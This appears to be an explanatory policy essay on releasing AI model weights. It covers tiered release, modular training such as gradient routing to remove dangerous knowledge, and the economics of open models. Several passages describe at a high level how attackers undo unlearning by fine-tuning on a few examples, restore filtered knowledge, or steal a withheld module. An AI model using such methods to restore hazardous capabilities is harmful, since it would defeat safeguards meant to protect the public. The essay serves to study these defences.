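Competitors can also defeat a system of tiers. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with biological and similar weapons, while DeepSeek let anyone download an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic. But if a similarly dangerous model is freely available, one company's restraint protects very little, so tiers need common tests and governments willing to enforce the results.

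Zuckerberg prefers a different compromise, in which developers would give the government unfinished versions of their models during training and provide engineers to help it secure critical systems. This would give officials a head start without delaying the public release. A head start of a few weeks would help much more in defending against hacking than against biological threats, where defences take far longer to build.

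### Making dangerous knowledge removable

Tiered release would be easier if a developer could publish most of a model and withhold only the dangerous part. In his July post about open weights, Dario Amodei mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open models safer.

A model's knowledge of any subject is normally spread across its weights, so nobody can cut out virology and leave the rest of biology. Modular training tries to separate the knowledge while the model is learning. In one technique, gradient routing, the developer labels the dangerous text and sets aside a group of weights for it. Training on the labelled text adjusts only those weights, while training on ordinary text adjusts the others. The developer can delete the set-aside weights after training.

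One training run would then produce two models. The developer could publish the version without the dangerous module and let vetted vaccine researchers use the complete version through a closed service. If the developer instead filtered the training data, the approach tested in *Deep Ignorance*, it would need a second training run to produce the complete version, which could cost more than $100 million at the largest scale.

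Removing knowledge after ordinary training is much less reliable. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers undid such "unlearning" by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The hazardous knowledge was still in the weights but harder to reach. If modular training works as intended, the published file would not contain that knowledge.

In modular training, the labels will miss some dangerous text, which then trains the ordinary weights. The module would also be attractive to thieves, since anyone who already had the public weights would need nothing else. As with filtering, an attacker can put some of the missing knowledge back, and the method works better for biology than for hacking.

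Amodei said only that such methods "may be" promising. A convincing test would involve training a large model this way, publishing the reduced version's results, and paying outside teams to try to restore the missing abilities with as much data and computing power as a serious attacker would have.

### What could end these combinations

Routing depends on open models being good enough for much of the work but not all of it. If open models fell two years behind and could handle only 40% of the jobs in the example above, the monthly bill would rise from $13,168 to $31,584. If they caught up completely, the company would have little reason to keep paying for Fable 5. Routing works well when open models lag by a few months, but neither open nor closed developers are trying to maintain that gap.

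If investigators traced a serious attack to an open model, the result could be a rule against releasing the weights of large models but not small ones. Google could go on publishing Gemma, but Meta might have to keep the next Muse Spark closed. Copies of older open models would stay in use, so companies that route work to them would notice the change only gradually, as those models fell behind.

A US ban on Chinese weights would affect American companies faster, because Chinese developers make most of the popular open models. Zuckerberg opposes a ban even though it would remove Meta's strongest competitors in open models. American companies could switch to Ergo, Nemotron or Muse Spark Open, but they would probably pay more or get weaker results. The Chinese government could cause the same problem by barring its developers from publishing their best models.

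Falling revenue is a slower threat. In July Mozilla estimated that open models handled roughly a third of AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. Google can pay for Gemma out of its other businesses, and Nvidia for Nemotron out of chip sales. Moonshot has no such business, so if investors stopped funding it, it would have to charge hosts more, wait longer to release its weights or stop publishing its best model.
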